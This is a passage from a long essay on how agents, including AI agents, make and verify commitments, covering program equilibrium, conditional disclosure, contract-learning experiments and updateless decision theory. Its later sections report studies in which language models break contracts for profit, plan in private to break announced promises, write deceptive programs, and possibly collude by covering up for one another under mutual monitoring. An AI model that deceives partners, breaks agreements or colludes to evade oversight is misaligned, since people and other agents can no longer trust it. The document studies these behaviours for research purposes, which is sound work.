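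The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 how such a rule could work. Each player submits a computer program that acts for them after receiving the other program's source code. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the simplest example, a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If Ada and Ben both submit it, each gets 2. If Ben submits anything else, Ada's program skips, and he gets 0 at most. Neither can gain by switching programs, so Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium.

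Neither farmer has to go first. Each chooses a program without knowing the other's choice, but the program has access to that choice before it acts. Ada can therefore offer to clean the ditch without letting Ben exploit the offer.

Comparing code is a crude test, because one extra space in Ben's program would make Ada's program skip. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, describe DupocBot, a more tolerant program that Critch and colleagues introduced. It looks for a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

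DupocBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other player will. Two copies of it cooperate with each other if they can search for long enough proofs, even though this condition looks circular. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 explains why. If a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, it can also prove S. Let S be the statement that both copies cooperate. If S had a short enough proof, both copies would find it and cooperate, which would make S true. The system can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both cooperate.

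### Too many stable agreements

Two programs that always skip are also in equilibrium, because neither farmer gains by cleaning for a program that will skip regardless. Adam Kalai and colleagues proved in 2010 that conditional commitments can make a huge range of outcomes stable. An outcome qualifies if the players can reach it and it gives each of them at least what they could secure for themselves while the others did their worst. Game theorists call results of this type folk theorems. Ada and Ben can each secure 0 by skipping, so all these agreements qualify:

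| What the two programs do when they match | Ada expects | Ben expects |
|---|---|---|
| Both always clean | 2 | 2 |
| Ben always cleans, Ada cleans 40 percent of the time | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| Ada always cleans, Ben cleans 40 percent of the time | 0.2 | 2.6 |
| Neither cleans | 0 | 0 |

The farmers no longer need to trust each other, but they still have to agree on terms. If Ada submits a program for the second row and Ben submits one for the first, the programs don't match and both get 0. If Ada can show Ben her finished program before he has written his, he does best to accept the second row, since he then gets 0.2 instead of 0. The commitment race therefore starts again, with programs in place of actions.

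In Chicken, refusing bad terms can also lead to a large loss. A driver's program could swerve when it meets a copy of itself and drive straight when it meets anything else. When two such programs meet, each driver gets −0.5. But when one of them meets a car with its steering wheel locked straight ahead, both drivers get −10, while the program's owner would have got −1 by swerving. If the program made an exception for cars that were already locked, drivers would again have a reason to lock their steering wheels first.

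Promises of payment can create the same kind of trouble. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) describes a lopsided game of Chicken in which the total payoff is highest when the first driver swerves and the second goes straight, which gives them 1 and 2 respectively. The first driver can prevent this outcome by promising to pay the second 20 if it happens. The promise makes swerving so expensive for the first driver that the second can be sure the first will go straight, and so the second swerves. The first driver then gets 2 and the second gets 0, and the first never has to pay.

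Geffner and colleagues consider a vote in which any player can cancel all the promises once they are public. Suppose two firms each earn 0 now, and would earn 10 and −3 if both switched to a new arrangement. If the first firm promises the second 6 for switching, they will earn 4 and 3. The second firm can insist on these terms by planning to cancel any smaller promise. But players can seldom cancel one another's binding contracts, so Geffner and colleagues propose small steps instead. The first firm adds at most 1 to its promise in each round, reaching 6 after six rounds. Either firm can stop the process at any point and return to the old arrangement, and neither can change the game enough in a single round to profit from doing so.

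Geffner and colleagues prove that small steps can reach nearly every outcome that maximizes the total payoff and leaves every player better off than the equilibrium they started from. The players still have to choose among these outcomes. For players who have not agreed on one, the paper suggests a default, such as an equal split of the gains. This would help if everyone accepted the same default, but Kokotajlo's two AIs went to war over this kind of disagreement.

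### Commitments that come back

The boomerang protocol also gives agents a chance to undo their commitments, but it is meant for hasty demands like those in Chicken. It needs a shared platform that records when each agent publishes a commitment. The platform might, for example, make every commitment binding after one minute.

1. Ada publishes a commitment to dare. A second later Ben, who hasn't seen hers, publishes the same commitment.
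2. Before the minute is up, each sends the platform a sealed decision to keep the commitment or withdraw it.
3. Only the later party may make this decision depend on the other's. Ben can therefore write "I withdraw if Ada keeps hers", while Ada has to give a plain answer.
4. Once both delays have ended, they open the decisions. Ada has kept her commitment, so Ben's lapses and he swerves.

A driver who is equally likely to be first or second expects −0.5 from this, compared with −0.53 when both could lock their steering wheels permanently. The gain is larger where the race was more destructive. The two AIs that could lock in a demand for 90 percent of a resource each expected to get only 18 percent of it. If the later one always withdrew its demand, one would get 90 percent and the other 10, an average of 50.

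The delay also gives them time to find something better. Ben might offer to pay Ada a little if they both stop, and invite her to make her decision depend on this new commitment. She has the right to refuse the invitation; otherwise, Ben could use his offer to weaken her position.

Each rule gives agents something new to race for, so the protocol needs further rules. Agents would hurry to end the delay early, so nobody may shorten it. An agent that sealed its decision at once would seem determined to keep its commitment, so agents have to wait before sealing. Ada might tell Ben what she had sealed, so anyone who learns a sealed decision early can cancel the commitment. She could get round this by announcing her decision and having a trusted go-between seal it for her. Last-minute offers need a deadline. The race to publish first is deliberately left in place.

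Ben can also ignore the order and dare anyway, hoping that Ada will back down or that future opponents will hear of his recklessness. And the protocol can't stop agents from binding themselves elsewhere. Agents are most likely to accept it before anyone knows who will be strong enough to do without it, which is another use for a veil of uncertainty. A harder problem is that the way designers build an agent can already commit it, long before it publishes anything, and no platform can timestamp that commitment or send it back.

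### Revealing facts only to those who won't exploit them

So far each side has known what the other wants. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's model, the buyer and seller lost worthwhile sales because neither could safely reveal what the object was worth to them. DiGiovanni and Clifton extend conditional commitments to such cases by letting an agent make its disclosures conditional too.

They illustrate this with two countries, A and B, on the verge of war. Suppose the territory they both want is worth 1 and fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. B would win with probability 0.8 if its army is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. A thinks there is only a 0.2 chance that B is strong, so its best offer is a 0.2 share of the territory. B accepts this if it is weak but fights if it is strong, because it then expects 0.7 from fighting. B could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but it keeps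 them out because they would also discover a weak point in its defences, which A could then attack.

Conditional devices let B admit the inspectors on the condition that A has bound itself not to attack the weak point and to offer B 0.75 if its army is strong. A strong B then gets 0.75 instead of 0.7, and A gets 0.25 instead of the 0.1 it would expect from a war.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for such devices. Any outcome the agents could reach by pooling all their information can be an equilibrium, provided each agent, knowing its own private facts, expects at least as much as it would get if the others punished it. An earlier theorem by Françoise Forges also required that no agent could gain by lying about its facts, and that requirement rules out full efficiency for the buyer and seller. Suppose their values again lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and each reveals their value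 only to someone bound to trade at the midpoint whenever the buyer's value is higher. A buyer with value b then expects to gain b²/4. This is never negative, so no buyer wants to refuse, and the same holds for sellers. Every worthwhile sale goes through, and together they get the full 1/6 without an outside subsidy.

In this result, DiGiovanni and Clifton's agents choose their devices at the interim stage, so the buyer and seller no longer have to sign before they learn their own values, as d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's contract required. But the devices cannot restore insurance, because Ada still has no reason to share once she knows that she has won the coin toss.

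The theorem also has demanding conditions:

- Agents can withhold a fact but cannot fake one.
- They can punish an agent that refuses to take part without revealing their own facts to it.
- They can see one another's devices.

The first condition is reasonable for the size of an army but much less so for how much an owner values an object. An AI agent might have to reveal its internal workings to prove how much it values something, and this could disclose a great deal else.

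*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) proposes limiting the damage from revealing a secret by making the other side forget it. AI agents would run inside secure hardware that can prove to outsiders which code it is running. A buyer's agent could inspect a secret there and erase it if the parties don't reach a deal. Without such a guarantee, a buyer who has seen the secret has no reason to pay for it. Schlegel and Sun report that the hardware slows AI systems by no more than about 7 percent. But it isn't completely secure, since attackers have extracted data from such chips by measuring things like the timing of memory access.

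### Commitments that others cannot check

A commitment influences other agents only through what they believe about it. Li (2026), in *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless*, studies a company that borrows from an investor and may later refuse to repay. If it refuses, a court gives its assets to the investor, so a company with more to lose can credibly promise to repay more. In Li's example, a company known to have assets of 1 offers 50 percent interest, borrows 0.5 and gains 0.25. A company known to have only 0.24 can't credibly promise more than 20 percent interest. It borrows 0.2 and gains 0.16.

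If the investor can't tell the two kinds of company apart, both offer 20 percent and both gain 0.16, however rare the poorer kind is. They could not all keep offering a high rate, with the investor lending a bit less to allow for defaults, because a rich company would gain by offering a slightly lower rate. A company that plans to default would not copy that offer, since it doesn't care about interest it won't pay and would only lose from getting a smaller loan. The investor should therefore conclude that the lower offer comes from a company that will repay, and so lends almost as much as before.

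The argument depends on the investor reasoning in this way about unexpected offers, and it covers only a single loan. Li notes that in studies of long relationships, private information about commitment does affect the contract. If the result holds for AI agents that meet once, an agent bound by its code would get no better terms than one that could easily rewrite its code, unless it could prove the difference. Partial proof helps only if it rules out the worst possibility. Li compares this to credit ratings, where each borrower gets the terms that suit the weakest borrower in its grade.

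Even slight errors in observing a commitment can remove its advantage. Li cites a 1995 result by the economist Kyle Bagwell, which the two firms from the first section can illustrate. The first firm hoped to make 6 units so that its rival would make only 3. Suppose the rival expects 6 but has a small chance of misreading the first firm's output, whatever that output is. If the rival reads 4.5, it will assume it has misread 6 and still make 3. The first firm would therefore rather make 4.5, so the rival has no reason to expect 6. If neither firm randomizes, the only equilibrium is for each to make 4, as if the first firm had never committed.

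Agents often know little about one another, such as which company built the other agent or how it answers a few test questions. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a set of probabilities about its opponent's code instead of the code itself. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, programs that could learn more about one another could sustain more cooperation in equilibrium. More cooperation also developed when successful programs spread through a population. Duclaux and colleagues warn that if people have AI agents check on one another, the agents may cooperate by covering up for each other, so designers may want them to know less.

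Checking a commitment can also take a lot of computation. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) reported in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* that a small neural network ran 10 to 20 times slower when its computation had to be proved cryptographically. Watching for breaches and punishing them takes less computation, but this fails when the gain from a single breach is large enough. Platform operators may also exploit their position. On blockchains, which are shared ledgers for digital transactions, the operators who order transactions can see other people's commitments as they arrive and insert their own just ahead of them. Such an operator would win every race to publish first under the boomerang protocol.

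### Agents that learn to sign contracts

Researchers have tested whether AI agents can use commitments when a reliable system enforces them. In *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), one agent proposes a contract before play begins, and any other agent can veto it. The contract moves rewards between agents according to what they do. In one prisoner's dilemma, each agent gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and the other agent gets −3. If a contract makes a defector transfer 1.5 to the other agent, a lone defector and a lone cooperator each end up with −1.5, so cooperating is better whatever the other agent does.

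Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if everyone can observe the whole game and the choice of contracts is wide enough, every equilibrium has the highest possible total payoff. The proposer keeps all the gain, since the others will accept anything that leaves them no worse off. If two or more agents can make proposals, the total may fall below the maximum.

They then trained groups of two, four and eight agents by trial and error in five games. In one, apples grow only while somebody cleans a river, so the agents that eat the apples can pay another to clean it. With contracts, the agents mostly earned much more in total than when each trained only for its own reward. In the more complicated games, agents that chose contracts while still learning how to play under them sometimes settled on poor ones, for example in larger groups at the river. Agents that first practised under randomly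 chosen contracts did better, although practising first didn't help in a simple game about contributing to a common fund.

In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), each agent announces what it would do, sees everyone else's announcement and then decides whether to commit. The announcements become binding only if all of them commit, and otherwise the agents act separately. An agent gains nothing by committing before the others, because any of them can still refuse.

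In the prisoner's dilemma, these agents learned to propose and accept mutual cooperation almost every time, and to defect whenever they had no agreement. Christoffersen and colleagues' method failed in the same test, and Zhu and colleagues attribute the failure to the lack of a hand-designed set of contracts. In each round of another game, one agent could gain 2 if the other lost 1, so no agreement about a single round could help both. When the agents could commit for several rounds at once, they learned to take turns, which gives each an average of 0.5 per round. In a game about contributing to a common fund, groups of 2, 3, 5 and 10 agents all reached agreement more than 99 percent of the time.

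These results partly reflect help from the designers. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium under Zhu and colleagues' rules, and agents may never discover the better equilibrium. For the common fund, the researchers therefore used a version of the training that penalized proposals that would leave any agent worse off than it would be with no agreement.

### Language models that sign contracts and read code

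In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of getting language models to cooperate. They paired six models from 2024 and 2025 with one another in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. Under the contract rules, each model proposed payments that depended on the players' actions. The models voted on the proposals, and the winner took effect only if every player accepted it. Under the mediator rules, the models chose a published plan for the mediator in the same way, and each could then let the mediator act for it. The table gives payoffs on a scale from 0, when everyone defects, to 100, when everyone cooperates. The last column shows what happens if users gradually switch to the models that earn the most.

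| Rules | Average payoff | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 7 | 2 |
| Reputation, with detailed histories | 23 | not calculated |
| Reputation, with simple histories | 32 | not calculated |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59 | 99 |
| Mediator | 70 | 100 |
| Contract | 80 | 100 |

In theory almost all of these rules can support full cooperation, so the large differences come from how well the models used them. One well-designed proposal was often enough for the whole group, but the gains were shared unevenly. Under contracts, one version of Google's Gemini 3 Flash earned 114 on average, more than it would have earned from full cooperation without payments, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice. Claude's earnings varied widely between games, so its average is a poor guide to how it would do elsewhere.

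In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had six models play against copies of themselves on 80 small boards. Players needed coloured chips to cross the squares, and on many boards at least one player couldn't reach the goal without the other's chips. The players negotiated contracts before anyone moved. Some contracts were in computer code that transferred chips automatically. Others were in ordinary language, and another model reread the negotiation on every turn to decide whether the contract covered a move. Wyse and colleagues found that contracts could produce better joint results than ordinary trading. The players already knew the board when they signed, so they were mainly uncertain about each other.

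Enforcement seems to be essential. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let three leading models announce their next action without being bound by it, over ten rounds of six games. A model could keep its word every time in one game and break it nearly every time in another. In the games with the most deception, the models had already planned in private to break more than 90 percent of the announcements they broke. Some models treated announcements as binding while others treated them as empty talk, which led to unequal payoffs from the first round on.

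Agents that read each other's code would not have to rely on announcements, but they would have to understand the code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave language models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would always cooperate with a partner that always cooperated. The best model was right 88 percent of the time, and 84 percent when meaningless strings replaced all the names in the code. Newer models would probably do better, but Bagwell's result is a reason to worry about even a few misreadings.

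Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had models write such programs themselves, in ten runs of ten rounds. Before each round, a model could read its opponent's previous program and rewrite its own, so each program bound it for only one round. Some models were instructed to deceive and wrote programs with feints and attempts at exploitation, but they did not earn substantially more than their opponents.

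The agents in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* had more left to learn when they signed. A supplier and a customer agreed on a several-week catering contract before either knew how prices would change or how much food would spoil or be lost in transit. When there was little uncertainty, the models wrote contracts that were good for both sides. In one highly uncertain setting, only three of nine pairings did, and a simple rule-based negotiator did better. The models rarely added clauses for changed circumstances unless the researchers told them to. Once the contract was running, they broke it for extra profit in 16 to 90 percent of episodes, even when it was easy to keep. Telling them not to, or describing penalties, reduced this to between 2.8 and 13.1 percent, but they then earned significantly less.

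## Can an agent learn freely and still follow the plan it would have chosen at the start?

The models that broke their catering contracts had good reasons to sign them, but within a few weeks they also had good reasons to stop complying. An updateless agent would not need a contract to bind it in such a case, because it does what looked best from its prior, whatever it has learned since. It therefore keeps the promises it would have wanted to make, even if it never had a chance to make them.

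### A promise nobody had time to make

The standard example comes from Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an honest being that predicts people perfectly, has tossed a fair coin. It came up tails, and Omega asks you for $100, for which you will get nothing in return. Omega says that if the coin had come up heads, it would have given you $10,000, provided it predicted that you would pay on tails. You had never heard of this game before the toss, and you will never meet Omega again.

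Paying now loses $100. Before the toss, however, the plan to pay has an expected value of $4,950 (half of $10,000 minus half of $100), and the plan to refuse is worth nothing. Anyone who had known about the game then would have wanted to commit to paying, perhaps by signing a contract to forfeit $1,000 if they refused. An agent that decides by what it knows now refuses to pay, while an updateless agent pays. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* makes paying sound less strange by describing it as cooperation with one's past self.

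Ada and Ben's coin toss for 100 can work like the Omega case, which nobody is likely to face. Once Ada knew she had won, she had no reason to share, and even conditional disclosure couldn't give her one. But suppose Ada and Ben can predict each other, and Ben would share his winnings only with someone who would have shared with him. An updateless Ada who has won then hands over 50, because before the toss that plan gave her an expected utility of 7.07 instead of 5. They can therefore insure each other even after learning the result. This insurance depends on how well they predict each other, since Ada would gain nothing from the plan if Ben shared or refused regardless of what she would do.

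Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory in 2009. The first version picked each act separately, which could lead to bad choices. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) gives the example of an agent that must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first press erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it chooses each press separately and thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the other press is red, it expects $4 from red and $2 from green, so it presses red. Dai's second version chooses the whole plan at once, so it presses green twice.

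Demski and colleagues prove that an agent of this second kind never strictly prefers to rewrite itself, as long as its payoff depends only on how it behaves and not on how it reaches its decisions. For any plan that includes rewriting itself, there is another in which it behaves the same way without changing its code, and so earns the same payoff. They find this result unsatisfying because such an agent makes all its choices in one enormous calculation, which no real agent could do. To extend the result to agents that choose one act at a time, they have to assume there are no traps like the red button.

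According to *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, updateless decision theory (UDT) looked more like a clear advance in its early days. It solved several problems at once, and nobody knew how long its own problems would stay open. Most of the open problems relevant here concern learning.

### Learning a fact and acting on it

An updateless agent can learn freely. An updateless farmer, for example, listens to the free forecast and picks the crop to suit it, because that was the best plan from the start. Updateless and updating agents act differently only when somebody else's behaviour depends on the agent's plan, as Omega's does.

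Updateless agents therefore don't have to be afraid of learning things, because they can read whatever they like and then react as their earlier self would have wanted. Knowledge itself could hurt them only if someone punished them for having it, which would normally harm the punisher too. But an updateless agent has to decide in advance which of its acts will depend on which facts, and it can get this wrong.

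An agent whose acts depend more on what it learns can respond better, but an opponent who predicts it can also exploit it more. In Chicken, always daring was better than swerving when dared only if the chance of a reckless opponent was below one in ten. A driver who puts that chance at 5 percent will therefore plan to always dare, while one who puts it at 20 percent will plan to swerve when dared. No general rule about how to use information can determine which plan is right, because that depends on who is actually on the road. If two drivers who both put the chance at 5 percent meet, they will both dare and crash.

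An agent can't escape this by learning everything first and deciding afterwards which facts to use. If that decision depends on what it has learned, an opponent can exploit the dependence just as before. Otherwise, the agent has ignored the facts, which is what it was trying to avoid.

More intelligence may help less than one would expect. An AI that gets better at Go will beat a particular human more easily, but not a copy of itself. Bargaining with an equally capable agent seems closer to the second case. As both sides improve, they get better at finding agreements and also at finding ways to take a little more than their share. The first effect may well be stronger. Capable agents may also notice that most kinds of thinking rarely let an opponent exploit them. But they have to notice this before they commit, and ability alone doesn't guarantee that they will.

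### Thinking a little before choosing a plan

Suppose Omega uses a distant digit of pi instead of a coin, and asks for $100 if the digit is odd. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit gives odd and even equal probabilities and plans to pay. If it calculates the digit first and finds that it is odd, paying looks like a pure loss. Thinking can therefore have the same effect as looking at a coin, even though it adds no outside evidence.

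Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) proposes that the agent think briefly, choose a plan for how to use the results of its later thinking, and then go on thinking. If the agent chooses before it can calculate the digit, it will plan to pay Omega, but it can still plan to use its later calculations for everything else.

The same approach helps against a predictor that has less computing power than the agent. Say the predictor puts a large prize in a box only if it predicts that the agent will take the box and leave a small extra prize behind. The agent could simulate the predictor and learn whether the box is full. It would then have no reason to leave the extra prize, and the predictor, predicting this, would leave the box empty. If the agent chooses its plan early, while its reasoning is still simple enough for the predictor to follow, it can plan to leave the extra prize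 and will find the box full.

The difficulty is knowing when to choose. An agent that waits too long will have learned things it would have been better off not depending on. If it chooses too early, its beliefs will be poor, and it may give weight to possibilities that a little more thought would have ruled out. Demski calls the method "just a dirty trick" because it offers no principled way to pick the moment. A reader suggested letting even earlier thoughts decide how to use the early ones, but the agent would then have to decide when to have those earlier thoughts.

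Demski's *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019) is more pessimistic. Even the best available theory of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements gives almost no guarantee of how good those probabilities will be after a short time. Demski also describes a meeting between two updateless agents as "a race to make the most uninformed decision", in which each wants to settle its plan first but also to understand how the other will react.

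Demski also compares updateless choice to a veil of ignorance. An agent coordinates with its other possible selves by going back to what it believed before it knew which of them it would be. This works for one agent because all its possible selves share a prior. Two agents may have started from different priors, in which case they are behind different veils and can't compare them from there. People can often assume that others' beliefs are close to their own because they have all spent years learning about the same world, but an updateless agent sets aside what it has learned.

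One compromise is to update on calculations but not on observations. The agent would still pay Omega when a real coin came up tails, but would refuse once it had calculated an odd digit of pi. Demski leans this way in the 2019 post, and a comment on Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) recommends something similar, relying on the prior for physics and on learning for logic. This is attractive because the agent never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly. It would lose money in the version with pi, but few people expect to be asked to bet on a digit they are about to calculate.

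Chicken is a bigger problem for this compromise. An agent that has read its opponent's program can calculate that the opponent will dare, and if it updates on that calculation, it will swerve. In the discussion below the 2019 post, one participant imagines playing against such an agent, which has far more computing power than any human. The human can drive straight on, because the agent will work this out and swerve. The boundary between empirical and mathematical uncertainty is also blurred, since an agent that reads the digit off a calculator's display learns a mathematical fact by observation. Demski finds it uncomfortable to treat the two kinds of uncertainty so differently and suspects there is no clean division between them.

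### A possibility that Alice never thought of

Both the early plan and the compromise assume that the agent's prior includes everything that matters. Like the parties to an incomplete contract, an agent may have left out something it never thought of. Macé and colleagues worry that AI systems in a commitment race will bind themselves before they have thought of something that matters, such as an idea of fairness that the other side may hold.

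Suppose Alice faces a driver who moves first but can predict what she will do. She has never conceived of a reckless opponent. She plans to dare and is certain that the other driver will foresee this and swerve. Then the other car keeps coming straight at her, and it occurs to her that some drivers might dare no matter what.

Ordinary learning can't deal with this because it only moves probability among the possibilities Alice already has in mind, which leaves none for a new one. She has experienced awareness growth, and has to decide again what her prior should have been. Macé and colleagues describe three ways in which an updateless agent could respond.

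- A closed-minded agent carries on with its original plan as if nothing had occurred to it.
- An open-minded agent asks what prior it should have had at the start, given everything it can now conceive of, and switches to the best plan from that prior that is still open to it.
- An unexploitable agent does the same, unless revising its plan would let someone exploit it, in which case it keeps to a plan it found acceptable before.

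Being open-minded differs from updating. Once an updating Alice sees the other car coming, she compares −1 for swerving with −10 for daring, so she always swerves. An open-minded Alice instead reconsiders how likely reckless drivers should have seemed at the start. If she settles on 5 percent, she still dares, even though she can see the other car coming. The table gives the average payoff of each approach, calculated from her revised prior.

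| Alice's approach | Reckless drivers at 5 percent | Reckless drivers at 50 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Updating | swerves, −1 | swerves, −1 |
| Closed-minded | dares, −0.5 | dares, −5 |
| Open-minded | dares, −0.5 | swerves, −1 |
| Unexploitable | dares, −0.5 | dares, −5 |

The unexploitable version matches the closed-minded one here because Alice's opponent can profit from her change of mind. It would behave differently if nobody could. If Alice had resolved to drive straight on and then realised that the bridge ahead might be down, both the open-minded and the unexploitable versions would brake. The closed-minded one would not. (A closed-minded plan can also become impossible to follow, if the agent discovers a rule that forbids what it planned to do.)

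### Exploiting an open mind

Suppose Alice has never thought of reckless drivers, but if she did, she would assign a 50 percent probability to facing one. Her opponent isn't reckless, but he can predict this. If he swerves, she never thinks of reckless drivers, and he gets −1. If he dares, she thinks of them and swerves, and he gets 0. He therefore dares so that she will consider that he might be reckless. Alice gets −1 against him, whereas she would have got 0 if she had been closed-minded.

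Macé and colleagues accept this drawback. Under Alice's revised prior, being open-minded has a 50 percent chance of losing her 1, if she meets the predictor, and a 50 percent chance of saving her 9, if she meets a reckless driver, so on average she is 4 better off. If she had known about both types from the start, she would also have chosen to swerve, and the predictor would still have exploited her. Macé and colleagues therefore prefer the open-minded version and think the unexploitable one gives too much weight to avoiding exploitation.

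This reply seems right only if the revised prior is taken as given. If opponents can influence what Alice thinks her prior should have been, they have a new reason to commit early. They can commit to something outrageous, let her find out about it, and hope she concludes she should have expected it.

How easy this is depends on how she sets the new prior. Macé and colleagues mention a simple but unrealistic method, the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability. Say Alice already has 12 types of opponent in mind, all of whom would swerve if they knew she would dare. If she adds one reckless type, it gets a probability of 1/13, which is below one in ten, so she dares. If the opponent can get her to think of two different reckless types, they get a combined probability of 2/14, so she swerves.

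Alice would be harder to manipulate if she reasoned about where reckless drivers come from, for instance by asking what kind of evolution or training would produce a taste for crashing. Another popular proposal is to keep the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities unchanged. But Alice needs to know how likely the new possibility is, and this rule doesn't determine that. Macé and colleagues add that some philosophers reject it as a general rule, because a new possibility may be evidence about the relative probabilities of the old ones.

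Alice could also have set aside some probability at the start for possibilities she hadn't thought of. This might have made her more cautious about committing, but it would not settle what she should do once she had identified one of those possibilities and was facing it.

Macé and colleagues give three circumstances in which an open-minded agent might want to become closed-minded. Revising plans may take too much computation, or the agent may fear ending up with beliefs or preferences that it doesn't now endorse. It may also find that others treat a closed-minded agent better, perhaps because a fixed plan is easier to simulate and so makes a more effective commitment. This third circumstance could bring back the commitment race that open-mindedness was meant to make less dangerous.

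### How long should the old prior rule?

Demski's 2024 essay goes further and argues that agents should sometimes give up their prior even when nothing new has occurred to them. Suppose Omega comes back every week about the same coin toss, each time asking for $100 and each time having been willing to pay $10,000 if the coin had come up heads. If the plan to pay was good in the first week, it is just as good in the hundredth, so an updateless agent pays for ever. Demski expects many readers to feel foolish paying long before the hundredth week. That reaction is weak evidence for giving up the prior, since some commenters on the essay were happy to keep paying.

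A stronger example is Lizard World, whose inhabitants reward anyone whose plan is to update. Suppose an agent's prior gave it a 1 percent chance of ending up there and receiving $500,000 if its plan was to refuse Omega on Earth. Under that prior, refusing is worth $5,000 on average, and paying is worth 99 percent of $4,950, or about $4,900. The agent therefore refuses Omega, and would still do so after decades on Earth without seeing a lizard, because its plan depends only on the prior.

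Agents need broad priors to learn about an unfamiliar world, and a broad prior is likely to contain many such possibilities. One reader objected that ordinary agents have the same problem. An agent that updates might give a high probability to a god who rewards people after death for never eating apples, and so never eat one. Demski replied that updateless agents face that problem as well as the lizards, and that the remedies available to other agents don't work against lizards. Another reader pointed out that for every world that rewards an act there may be one that punishes it. Demski admitted overstating the case but doubted that everything would cancel out.

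One possible remedy is to update the prior after a delay. The agent always follows the plan that looked best given what it believed some time ago, so it eventually takes every fact into account. If the delay is one year, the agent pays Omega for a year and then stops, because the old coin toss is by then part of its prior. It still pays when Omega arrives with a new coin. Demski offers a principle of this kind, called Eventual Learning, to show what updateless agents can lack, but does not endorse it as a rule all rational agents must follow.

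One objection is that such an agent would want to rewrite itself, because according to its original prior, stopping after a year is a mistake and it would do better without the delay. Demski answers that this matters only if the original prior deserves trust. Philosophers who describe Omega's game stipulate that the coin is fair and the story true, but a real agent has to find out which game it is in.

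Demski makes the point with an imagined AI whose designers have narrowed down the right prior to two candidates but can't tell which is correct, though the AI will be able to. If one candidate would lead to disaster, the designers want the AI to find out which is right and act on the answer, even if its plan looked better under an even mixture of the two. The argument is persuasive for an AI built by people who are unsure of their own beliefs. It is less clear how an agent should tell whether it has found a better prior or merely learned something its old prior already took into account.

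### A bargain between hypotheses

Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) turns this into a specific proposal, illustrated with an example. An AI's designers think people value either rainbows or puppies, with even odds, and the AI will soon be able to find out which. Filling the world with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. If only the actual world matters, the best plan is to find out which one people value and fill the world with it, which is worth 95 on average.

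But people may also care about what happens in worlds that turn out not to be real. Suppose those who value rainbows value them just as much in the world where people prefer puppies, and those who value puppies value them just as much in the world where people prefer rainbows. Making rainbows in both worlds is then worth 200 if rainbows are the right value and nothing if they are not, an average of 100. Giving the people in each world what they prefer is still worth 95. An updateless AI would therefore make only rainbows, even after discovering that everybody wanted puppies.

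Demski proposes treating the two hypotheses as parties to a negotiation. If they can't agree, the AI does what an updating agent would do, so each hypothesis gets at least as much as it would under updating. The AI picks the plan that maximizes the product of their gains over this fallback, which is the Nash bargaining solution. In the example, the hypotheses have nothing to trade, so the AI makes puppies for people who want puppies.

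In other cases, both hypotheses can gain from a deal. Suppose puppies are twice as easy to produce in the world where people love rainbows, and rainbows are twice as easy to produce in the world where people love puppies. If the AI makes whatever is easier in each world, the rainbow hypothesis gets 200 instead of 100 and the puppy hypothesis gets 180 instead of 90. An AI that simply updated would miss this gain, because once it knew which world it was in, it would stop caring about the other world.

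The bargain still produces an updateless plan, but the plan is based on a prior whose weights the bargain has adjusted. This can limit how many times the agent pays Omega. In the 2024 essay, Demski gives the agent $500 and has Omega call five times about one coin. Suppose the agent maximizes the product of what it would have after heads and what it would have after tails. Paying twice leaves it with $20,500 after heads or $300 after tails, a product of 6.15 million. Paying a third time lowers the product to 6.10 million, so the agent stops at two.

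A critic in the discussion of *Geometric UDT* asked why the AI shouldn't just make rainbows. If people really care about both worlds equally, rainbows are easier to make and there is no point in finding out which world is real. Demski replied that the bargain is better by people's true values, whatever those are, but that isn't so if people value rainbows, because the bargain then gives them 100 and the updateless plan would have given 200. The bargain protects people against getting nothing, but gives them 5 less on average. Designers who fear building an AI that ignores what people turn out to want may think this protection well worth the loss.

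The method also fails when hypotheses are directly opposed. If puppies are exactly as good under one hypothesis as they are bad under another, no plan can be better under both, so the product of the gains can never rise above zero. The AI then has no reason to prefer even a change that would be better under every other hypothesis and make no difference under these two. Demski expects this to be common in systems built by machine learning, which may consider so many possible values that every one has an exact opposite. Since no plan would then improve on the fallback under every hypothesis, Demski suggests looking for one that improves on it only under a winning coalition of hypotheses, chosen so that it almost certainly includes what people really value.

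## How should an AI agent prepare for threats before it meets them?

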